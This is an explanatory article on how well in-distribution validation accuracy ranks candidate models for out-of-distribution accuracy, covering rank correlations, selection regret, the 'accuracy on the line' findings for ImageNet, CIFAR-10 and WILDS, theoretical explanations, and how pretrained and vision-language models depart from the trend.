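# How well in-distribution validation accuracy ranks models for out-of-distribution performance

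## How validation accuracy ranks candidate models

In model selection, a developer chooses one model from several trained candidates. The candidates may differ in architecture, training method, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which the developer fixes before training), or only in the random seed. The developer usually sets aside part of the data before training, measures every candidate's accuracy on it, and keeps the most accurate one.

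Choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy assumes that later data will resemble earlier data, which is often false. For example, a pathology lab may train on slides from three hospitals and sell the model to a fourth, or an ecologist may train on photographs from one set of forest cameras and then put up cameras in another valley. Each has several trained models and a validation set from the original locations, but no data from the new one.

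When choosing a model, the candidates' out-of-distribution accuracy matters less than their order. If every model loses 20 points, their ranking doesn't change. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) make this point for biological data in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*. They argue that selection can still work when the target is harder, but fails when the shift changes which model is best, however precisely the developer has measured the validation loss. The broader evidence is mixed. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) cite work in which out-of-distribution accuracy rises almost linearly with in-distribution accuracy, and other work that found no relation or an inverse one.

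### Source, target and the features that change

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. For the ecologist, held-out photographs from the original cameras are ID and photographs from the other valley are OOD. Researchers also call the training distribution the source domain and the different distribution the target domain. A source can consist of several domains, like the three hospitals. ID validation accuracy is accuracy on held-out source examples.

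Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss $\ell$ that measures the error on one example, ERM looks for the model $f$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Domain generalization is the problem of training on several source domains to do well on an unseen one, such as training on slides from three hospitals to do well on slides from a fourth. ERM pools the training slides and lowers the average loss, ignoring which hospital each slide came from. Methods built for domain generalization often use the hospital labels, for instance by pushing the model towards features that behave alike in all three hospitals. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that such a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its hyperparameters, because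 that choice needs its own assumption about how target data relate to source data. The paper's testbed, DomainBed, offers ID validation accuracy as one selection rule, under the name training-domain validation. It also includes oracle selection, which uses labelled target data, purely as a reference point.

Models can rank differently on source and target data because they rely on different features. A core feature has the same relation to the label in both, while a spurious feature predicts the label in the source but less well, or wrongly, in the target. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an airplane, which people label as such whatever its colour and whether it is in the air or on the ground. Wings and fuselage are core features, and blue sky is spurious if the training photographs mostly show planes in flight and the target photographs show them parked.

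Ye and colleagues then separate diversity shift from correlation shift. Diversity shift is the appearance of features in the target that the source lacks. The image dataset PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, so a model trained on the other three styles meets its first sketch at test time. In correlation shift both sides contain the same features, but these go with different labels: Colored MNIST tints handwritten digits red or green, and the link between tint and label flips between training and test. Formally, let $p$ and $q$ be the source and target distributions and $z$ a non-core feature. Let $\mathcal{S}$ hold the values of $z$ that occur on only one side and $\mathcal{T}$ the values that occur on both. Then

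$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1, and the square root in correlation shift gives little weight to features that are rare in either the source or the target. For example, suppose a dataset has equal numbers of planes and cars, with half the pictures taken against sky and half against tarmac. In the source, 90% of the sky pictures show planes and 90% of the tarmac pictures show cars; in the target, both shares drop to 10%. Both backgrounds occur equally often in the source and target, so diversity shift is 0, while correlation shift is ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8. If the target pictures are all taken inside a hangar instead, the source and target share no backgrounds, so diversity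 shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0.

Real datasets don't come with $z$, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell source examples from target examples and estimate the densities on the features it learns. Most of the datasets they measured show mainly one of the two kinds of shift. ImageNet-V2 is a re-collected test set for the ImageNet image benchmark, and its pictures look just like the originals to a person, but the estimate shows a non-trivial amount of correlation shift.

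Neither quantity determines how the candidates rank, which also depends on how unevenly they use the shifting features. In some cases, source data cannot determine the ranking even in principle. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) describe one such case in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In every source domain, images labelled 0 have a red background and images labelled 1 have a blue one, while in all other domains the colours are swapped. No one could tell from the training data alone whether the task is to classify digits or colours.

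### Measuring agreement in a pool of six

Suppose a developer has six models, with the following (invented) accuracies in percent.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | ID rank | OOD rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 75 | 54 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 80 | 58 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 88 | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 90 | 65 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 91 | 60 | 1 | 3 |

Pearson's correlation, $r$, is the covariance of the two columns of accuracies divided by the product of their standard deviations. It measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Here it is 0.91, which looks excellent.

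A straight line fitted to raw accuracies can extend past 100%. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, therefore apply the probit transform to both axes before fitting a line. The transform is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It sends 50% to 0, about 84% to 1 and about 98% to 2, so the 14 points from 84 to 98 cover as much of the axis as the 34 points from 50 to 84. On this scale, they found that many image classifiers fall near a single rising trend line. For the six models, the transform lowers $r$ from 0.91 to 0.88. It preserves order, so measures that depend only on order don't change. Miot (2018), in *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies*, shows the same invariance for a logarithmic transform.

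Spearman's rho measures how well the two orderings agree, whatever the shape of the curve. With $d_i$ the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ models,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{6 \times 35} = 0.77.$$

Kendall's tau compares models in pairs. Six models make 15 pairs. ID and OOD accuracy agree on which model is better in 12 of them and disagree in three (D and E, D and F, E and F), so tau is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. Tau is the easiest of the three measures to interpret. As Miot explains, a value of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs agree. If someone picked two models at random from this pool, the one with higher ID accuracy would also have higher OOD accuracy 80% of the time.

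The developer, however, chooses F, the model with the highest ID accuracy, and gets 60% on the target when D would have given 66%. Selection regret is the OOD accuracy of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one, here 6 points. Choosing at random from the pool would give 58.8% on average, so selecting by validation accuracy, with a rho of 0.77, gained the developer 1.2 points. Kay and colleagues, who define regret in terms of loss, note that computing it requires target labels, so researchers can measure it in a benchmark but the developer can't when choosing a model.

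Rho and tau don't capture the 6 points because they weight every part of the ordering equally. If the same six models had OOD accuracies of 58, 54, 50, 60, 65 and 66, the bottom three would be reversed and the top three would stay in order. Rho would again be 0.77 and tau 0.60, but F would now be the best model on the target and regret would be zero. *What to Pre-Train on?* (2021) prefers regret to Spearman's rho partly because rho penalizes mistakes at the bottom of a ranking as heavily as mistakes at the top. As *Which Model to Transfer?* (2020) points out, perfect correlation guarantees zero regret, but regret can be zero even when correlation is low.

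In practice, a method that ranks models better can still choose a worse one. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) compared methods that pick a vision-language model for a task without using any of the task's images. When two methods differed, the one with the better score on a Kendall-type ranking measure had the higher regret in 43.1% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Regret depends only on the model the score ranks first, so it doesn't measure how well the score ranks the others. For this reason, *The Challenges of Hyperparameter Tuning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2023) recommends supplementing regret with rank correlation. Rank correlation (rho or tau) is more useful to a developer who only wants to discard the worse half of a pool before testing the rest, while regret is more useful to one who will ship the top model.

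### The same shift, a different pool

Without models A, B and C, the table shows ID accuracy rising from 88 to 91 while OOD accuracy falls from 66 to 60, which gives a rho of −1. The shift and the accuracies of D, E and F are the same as before, so the correlation depends on which models are compared as well as on the shift. A developer who has done any tuning is usually choosing from a pool like D, E and F.

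Part of this effect is plain arithmetic that medical statisticians know well. A study of 150 diabetic adults found a correlation of 0.85 between waist size and body mass index, and its authors then took the weaker correlations inside the middle weight bands for a finding about those patients. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, reply that cutting any dataset into narrow bands lowers the correlation in each, even though the underlying line stays the same. Suppose OOD accuracy equals a line of slope $b$ in ID accuracy plus scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of ID accuracy in the pool. Then

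$$r = \frac{b\,s}{\sqrt{b^2 s^2 + \sigma^2}}.$$

Suppose OOD accuracy rises by 0.7 points for each point of ID accuracy, and models scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation $r$ between ID and OOD accuracy is then 0.94 in a pool whose ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, but only 0.33 if that standard deviation is 1 point.

So a weak correlation among close candidates may just be ordinary scatter around a good trend. A narrow range can't by itself make a positive trend negative, but three models can fall in reverse order by chance. Three models have six possible orderings, so chance alone gives a rho of −1 one time in six. The 6 points of regret are real whether or not the reversal is due to chance.

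Medical imaging supplies a measured example. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) studied scores for choosing among saved versions of models adapted to a new domain. Among the ten versions that a score rated highest for each algorithm, its rank correlation with target accuracy was −0.04. (These scores serve a setting where unlabelled target images are available, so they are cousins of ID validation accuracy rather than the thing itself.)

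Nagarsekar and colleagues found that the sign of the correlation can depend on which models are in the pool. They trained 48 configurations per pool and calculated the Spearman correlation between validation loss and loss on the target. On the Amylase protein task, the correlation was −0.75 for the full pools. Some of the networks had collapsed, giving almost the same output for every input. These networks did badly on validation but well on the target, where hardly any model beat a constant guess. After the researchers filtered out the collapsed networks, the correlation was 0.01. The distribution shift also matters. With the same filter, correlations on the molecular tasks ranged from 0.44 to 0.77.

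The performance a developer loses by selecting models on ID validation varies widely. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) trained 64 candidates on each of eight image tasks and found a mean regret of 0.94 points for pooled ID validation, which is small compared with the gap of 2.8 to 9.5 points between the best and median candidates. In *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), the setting with the best validation score was not the best on at least one OOD test set in five of six hyperparameter searches, though several of those misses lowered the overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) found a larger loss when it tested models on combinations of attributes that never occurred together in training. ID selection fell 9.26 points short of oracle selection on average.

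### Sampling error in the validation score

Even with no shift at all, a finite validation set can't order close candidates reliably. A model with true accuracy $a$, scored on $n$ independent examples, has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

If a model scores 90% on 2,000 validation examples, the standard error of its accuracy is 0.67 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88.7% to 91.3%. Halving the standard error takes 8,000 examples.

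The difference between two models' scores includes the error in both. If E and F truly have ID accuracies of 90% and 91% and make their mistakes independently, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.93 points, and the scores will rank them in the wrong order about one time in seven. Real candidates tend to fail on the same examples, which makes the difference less noisy. Its standard error depends mainly on the share of examples on which exactly one of the two models is right. If that share is 5%, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and the wrong order comes up about one time in 40.

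When a developer picks the model with the highest validation score from a large pool, that score tends to overstate the model's true accuracy. If 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 90% and their errors are independent, the highest of their scores will average about 91.3%, even though the selected model is no better than the rest.

A larger validation set reduces sampling error but not variation between training runs. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) ranked eight architectures under two tuning rules. On one language dataset, the two rankings differed only in the order of one adjacent pair. The pair's accuracies differed by 0.30 points, while the standard deviation between runs of the same architecture was 1.34 points.

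A larger source validation set does not help with the shift either. D and F differ by 3 points in ID accuracy, roughly three standard errors at 2,000 examples, so a developer who prefers F is probably right that it is more accurate on the source distribution. Using 20,000 examples would only make the developer more confident in F, which does worse than D on the target.

Target test sets are finite too, which biases measured regret upwards. If all the candidates were equally good on the target, one would still score highest on the test sample by luck, and measured regret would be positive unless the developer had happened to choose that one.

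## CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models that fall on one trend line

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers against the same two public test sets. CIFAR-10 has tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. After so much reuse, the leading models might have been the ones that happened to suit these test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new versions of both test sets.

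"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (Recht et al., 2019) introduced new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The images came from the original sources, and the labelling followed the original process as closely as possible. Accuracy was lower on the new test sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points for ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed.

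| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 6 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet-Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A-Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
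| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

The ImageNet model with the highest accuracy on the original test set ranked third on the new images, and the model that ranked first on the new images had originally ranked fourth. Both scored 72.2% on the new images, so a developer who had chosen by original accuracy would have had a selection regret of less than 0.1 points.

A straight line fits the raw accuracies well, with a slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet, so each extra percentage point on the old test set corresponds to more than one on the new test set. If the most accurate models had merely adapted to the old test images, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones.

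Recht and colleagues suspected that small differences in human labelling had made the new images harder. For ImageNet, they built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how many paid labellers had to agree that a picture showed its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version closest to the original procedure and rose by 2.1 points on the version with the highest agreement. For all three versions, a line fitted the relationship between original and new accuracy well. This choice in data cleaning therefore had a large effect on accuracy but not on the order of the models.

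### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on several test sets of unaltered images. A line fitted to the standard models explained practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 ($r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding), a rebuilt test set and about the mildest shift there is. It explained 95% on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual scenes and poses, and 95% and 83% on two sets of video frames. The 83% figure probably reflects categories that match ImageNet's badly.

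With a line this tight, researchers can ask whether a model does better on the shifted data than its ID accuracy would suggest. Let $\beta(x)$ be the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$e(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)).$$

Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. If the line predicts 68% for the first and 77% for the second, their effective robustness is +7 and −1 points. The first model is far more robust in this sense, but the second is still better to deploy, because its predicted accuracy is 9 points higher, which outweighs the 8-point difference in effective robustness.

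Because the trend line rises with ID accuracy, validation accuracy misranks two models exactly when the weaker model's advantage in effective robustness exceeds the gap between the line's predictions for them. Among accurate ImageNet models, Taori and colleagues found few differences in effective robustness large enough to matter. Most techniques meant to improve robustness left models on the line. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, and even these gained little on ImageNet-V2 and similar test sets. Effective robustness there was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram images, and −0.23 for a network trained on 300 million images.

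High effective robustness isn't a reason to prefer a model, either. Taori and colleagues scored models on the worst frame from a short stretch of video, and networks trained on images that an algorithm had altered to fool them averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But the ones built on a ResNet-50, a common image network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary version, so rejecting them for their lower validation accuracy would have been correct.

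The relation can also be nonlinear without changing the order of models much. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than that network score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and above that accuracy each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A single straight line fits these results badly, but validation accuracy still picks out good models among the more accurate ones. The less accurate models have almost no differences in ImageNet-A score to rank.

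### Three thousand models

Miller and colleagues tested how far the pattern extends beyond ImageNet and the usual neural networks. Their procedure was to train many models on data from one distribution, varying the architecture, training algorithm, random seed and amount of data, and to measure each model's accuracy on a test set from that distribution and on one from a shifted distribution. They then plotted one accuracy against the other after the probit transform and fitted a line. In all, they trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and ran about 100,000 evaluations, many on models saved partway through training.

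The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line explains.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes but pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
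| YCB-Objects, rendered objects whose position the model estimates | The same objects on new background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, wildlife cameras; models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS; models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

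The wildlife data come closest to the ecologist's problem from the previous section, but they have the loosest fit. Measurement error probably explains part of this. Miller and colleagues scored these models by macro F1, which gives rare and common species equal weight. Some species have ten or fewer photographs in the test set, so the scores are noisy.

For ranking, $R^2$ is easier to interpret as the share of model pairs that ID and OOD accuracy put in the same order. If the transformed accuracies were jointly normal, an $R^2$ of 0.997 would correspond to about 98% of pairs. The share would be 96% for the satellite images, 89% for the pretrained wildlife models and 76% for those trained from scratch. These conversions are rough because real pools of models don't follow a normal distribution.

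The pools are also very wide, which raises the correlation, as in the example of the diabetic adults. On CIFAR-10, they run from simple classifiers that work directly on pixels to strong neural networks. Ranking ten similar models by validation accuracy can therefore produce a fair number of mistakes, even when a thousand varied models fall almost perfectly on a line. If a developer's candidates span a tenth of the range and scatter around the line as much as before, an $R^2$ of 0.997 drops to 0.77, with 84% of pairs in the right order, and 0.984 drops to 0.38, with 71% in order. Some of that scatter comes from finite test sets (CIFAR-10.2 has 2,000 test images), so validation accuracy may rank the models' true out-of-distribution accuracy better than these figures suggest.

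### Tuning moves models along the line

The models a developer chooses between often share an architecture and differ only in their settings. To imitate this, Miller and colleagues took three kinds of CIFAR-10 model (a linear classifier on pixels, a classifier on random image features, and a ResNet) and changed one thing at a time.

They first varied the hyperparameters, which for the ResNet were depth (18 to 101 layers), learning rate, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). For the other two kinds of model they varied the strength of regularization and, where it applied, the number of features. Next they evaluated the ResNets after every one of 350 passes through the training data. Finally they trained on random subsets of between 1,000 and 40,000 of the 50,000 training images. Stopping early or removing data lowered both accuracies, and in all three experiments the models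 stayed on the line from the main experiment, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 on CIFAR-10.2.

The same tests gave the same result on CINIC-10 and the foggy images. On the satellite images, $R^2$ was above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for accuracy in the worst region. Taori and colleagues had found something similar on ImageNet, where cutting the number of images per class by up to a factor of 32 or training on fewer classes changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

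So on these datasets, a developer who tunes for validation accuracy also tunes for OOD accuracy. The exception was the wildlife data. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on wildlife photographs, those with some weight decay lay above the line of those with none, so validation accuracy would rank them too low for OOD performance. This did no harm here, because the models that scored best on both old and new cameras used no weight decay.

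How a developer splits off the validation data can matter more than any setting. Wildlife cameras take pictures in bursts, and an earlier version of the dataset assigned each image at random to training or ID testing, so pictures of the same animal from the same burst ended up in both sets. With that split, ID and OOD scores were much less closely related. The pretrained networks formed a nearly vertical line, with similar high ID scores and widely different scores on new cameras. The version in the table splits the images by date instead. The new cameras are equally new in both versions, so a careless split can make ID scores a poor way to rank models even where a careful split would make them useful.

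### Why a line appears

Older theory doesn't predict any of this. Its standard results only bound the gap between a model's ID and OOD accuracies by some distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 10 points, a model with 90% ID accuracy and another with 91% could each have OOD accuracy anywhere from about 80% to 100%, and either could be the more accurate one OOD.

Recht and colleagues suggested a simple picture that does produce a line. Every image $i$ has a difficulty $\tau_i$, every model $j$ has a skill $s_j$, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the difficulties in test set $k$ are normally distributed with mean $m_k$ and variance $v_k^2$, the model's accuracy on that set is

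$$\Phi\left(\frac{s_j - m_k}{\sqrt{v_k^2 + 1}}\right).$$

The probit transform removes the outer $\Phi$, so what remains is a straight-line function of skill. Both test sets measure the same skill, so each transformed accuracy is also a straight-line function of the other, with a slope of $\sqrt{v_1^2+1}/\sqrt{v_2^2+1}$. That slope is always positive. The picture replaces a cruder one from *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), in which a test set mixes "easy" and "hard" images and the shift changes the proportions. (This gives a line in the raw accuracies, which fits less well.)

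Because skill is a single number here, no model can be better than another at one kind of image and worse at a different kind, so the order can't change. Recht and colleagues offer this only to illustrate how a line could arise.

Miller and colleagues instead start from the data and prove that a line follows. They consider two equally common classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. An input $x$ has $d$ coordinates and follows a normal distribution centred on $\mu y$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The shift changes the centre and the noise to

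$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the original difference between the classes that survives, $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, $\beta$ is how far the centre moves in that direction, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the noise grows. The models are linear classifiers, which weight the coordinates by a vector $\theta$ and predict the sign of $\theta^\top x$. If $\theta$ doesn't depend on $\Delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

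$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

In words, transformed OOD accuracy equals transformed ID accuracy times $\alpha/\gamma$, up to an error that shrinks as the number of coordinates grows.

The proof is short. For an input from class 1, the score $\theta^\top x$ is normal with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\lVert\theta\rVert\sigma$, and the classifier is right when the score is positive. ID accuracy is therefore $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu/(\lVert\theta\rVert\sigma))$, and the probit transform recovers the ratio of signal to noise inside the brackets. After the shift that ratio becomes

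$$\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\lVert\theta\rVert\sigma} + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is the old ratio times the slope, and the second depends on how well the classifier lines up with the random direction. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. Their overlap is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.003 for $d = 100{,}000$ coordinates. Source data contains no information about $\Delta$, so the theorem covers any linear classifier trained only on that data, regardless of the training method.

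Miller and colleagues used a slope of 0.7 in their simulation. At that slope, a model with 90% ID accuracy has a transformed accuracy of 1.28, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which corresponds to 81.5% OOD accuracy. A model with 95% ID accuracy goes from 1.64 to 1.15, which corresponds to 87.5%. Both models lose about 8 points, and the better one stays ahead because multiplying by a positive number and transforming back both preserve order. The gap between them widens from 5 points to 6, so a slope below 1 on the transformed scale can correspond to a slope above 1 in raw accuracy, as it does on the rebuilt test sets.

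The error term can still change the order of models with similar ID accuracy. In the simulation ($\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, $\sigma \approx 0.032$ and $d = 100{,}000$), it typically moves transformed accuracy by 0.05, or about 1.3 points for a model near 81.5%. Two classifiers with ID accuracies of 90% and 91% are only 0.04 apart on the transformed OOD scale. If their weight vectors are perpendicular, the random direction affects each separately, and the shift reverses their order about 28% of the time. If the weight vectors are nearly parallel, the errors largely cancel and a reversal is less likely.

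### Noise that breaks the line

The theorem assumes that the noise has the same variance in every direction, which isn't true of photographs. Suppose inputs vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and the shift adds noise with variance 0.1 in all of them. A variance of 1 rises only to 1.1, while a variance of 0.01 rises to 0.11, eleven times as much. Classifiers that rely on the low-variance directions can do very well on source data and then lose most of their advantage under the shift. How much a model loses therefore depends on how much weight it puts on each direction, which ID accuracy doesn't measure.

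Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 by evaluating the same models on test images with two kinds of added noise. When the noise was equally strong in every direction, $R^2$ was only 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, so that it was strong where the images varied and weak elsewhere, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the two sets of noisy images differ little except in the pattern of the noise.

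In a simulation with unequal variances, linear models with a stronger penalty on the squared size of their weights did better on the shifted data. A developer who tuned that penalty by validation accuracy could easily set it too low.

The theory can't yet predict which real shifts will produce a linear trend. Adding fog to CIFAR-10 images produces one, but adding plain noise doesn't, and neither does switching to tissue slides from a new hospital. Miller and colleagues also found that many artificial corruptions gave a cleaner trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but they don't explain why.

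### Models that make the same mistakes

Another explanation makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that image classifiers tend to misclassify the same images. They define the dominance probability of two models as the probability that the less accurate one is right and the more accurate one is wrong. If it is zero, the more accurate model correctly classifies every image that the other does. Two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% would have a dominance probability of 0.14 if their errors were independent. Among 66 ImageNet models, Mania and Sra found that every pair had a dominance probability below 0.09, and about three quarters of pairs were below 0.05.

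Their second condition limits how much the shift can change the probability of each pattern of right and wrong answers that any three models can give on an image, such as "only the best model is right". Patterns in which all three are right or all three are wrong don't count, since they move all the models' accuracies up or down together. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, none of the other patterns became more than 38% more likely or 31% less likely, give or take less than one percentage point.

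Neither condition is enough alone. Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right everything the weaker ones do. If the shift can be of any size, pictures that only the two better models recognize could make up 40% of the new test set, and the accuracies could become 50%, 90% and 90%, far from a line. Mania and Sra construct a case in which models with the same ID accuracies make their mistakes independently and the shift is only as large as the one between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. The accuracies become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the second model drops below the first. When both conditions hold, the middle model can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two.

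That result concerns how straight the trend is. For a pair of models, the same inequalities guarantee the OOD order only if the gap in ID accuracy is large. With a dominance probability of 0.05 and the limits measured on ImageNet-V2, the gap must be nearly 9 points. With tighter limits that cover 95% of the patterns, a little over 3 points is enough. The real rankings were much more reliable than these worst cases, but the calculation suggests that the order is least certain for models that fail on different images. A developer can compute dominance probabilities from the validation set alone, but checking the second condition requires labelled target data.

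Mania and Sra's account also makes the probit transform look less special. On ImageNet-V2, a line fit to the raw accuracies has an $R^2$ of 0.988, compared with 0.998 after the transform. Two joined line segments reach 0.997 without the transform. Mania and Sra don't know why the models are so alike, but they name shared training data as one possible reason.

### A different line for different training data

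All of this applies to models trained on the same source data. Many developers now use fine-tuning, in which they take a network that someone else trained on a larger dataset and train it further on their own data. Such a network may not meet the Gaussian theorem's assumption that the model is independent of the shift, because the larger dataset may contain examples that resemble the target.

Miller and colleagues found that the effect of pretraining depends on the task. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images were more accurate on both source and target data, but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, they formed a separate line. One conjecture is that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps with new camera positions, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly above.

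Models used without fine-tuning deviate more clearly from the line. Every CIFAR-10 class corresponds to one or more ImageNet classes, so Miller and colleagues could apply ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without task-specific training, which is known as zero-shot prediction. These networks lay above the CIFAR-10 line, on a separate line with a smaller drop in accuracy. That makes sense, since they were trained on neither data source and so had not been fitted to the original test set's distribution. Their accuracy was still lower on the rebuilt images, so part of the drop must come from those images being harder.

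CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, departs furthest from the trend line on ImageNet. It classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. Miller and colleagues found two CLIP models well above the line on all the ImageNet shifts they tried, but only slightly above it on CIFAR-10. On the satellite images, CLIP with a newly trained final layer stayed near the line, possibly because the web has few satellite images. Mania and Sra guess that CLIP makes different mistakes from earlier models, in which case one of their two conditions would not hold.

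Validation accuracy can therefore misrank models trained on different data, even if every model lies exactly on its own group's line. Suppose a developer compares a network trained on the source data, with 90% ID accuracy, and a zero-shot model with 88%. The first lies on the line with slope 0.7 and gets 81.5% on the target. If the second lies on a line with slope 0.9, it gets 85.5%. Choosing by validation accuracy selects the first and loses 4 points on the target, though the ranking within each group would have been perfect. Miller and colleagues mention a consistent result from CLIP's developers, who kept the training set fixed and varied the architecture and the amount of computation. The models again fell on a clear line, above the old one.

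### Current vision and vision-language models

More recent comparisons suggest that the gap between groups has persisted. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) evaluated a large collection of image classifiers. Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text as CLIP does, took 14 of the top 15 places for OOD accuracy. The best of them reached 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best model trained on a large set of images without labels or text. Both groups had very large training sets, so the researchers suspect that training on language helps in ways that the amount of data doesn't explain. They also repeated earlier studies that had reached different conclusions and reproduced most of those results by using similarly small pools of models, which suggests that a line fitted to only ten networks can mislead.

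"In-distribution" is also harder to define for vision-language models. If a model has learned from much of the web, a benchmark's validation set isn't a sample from its training distribution the way held-out CIFAR-10 images are for a CIFAR-10 network. The same validation set may therefore be in-distribution for some of the models being compared and not for others.

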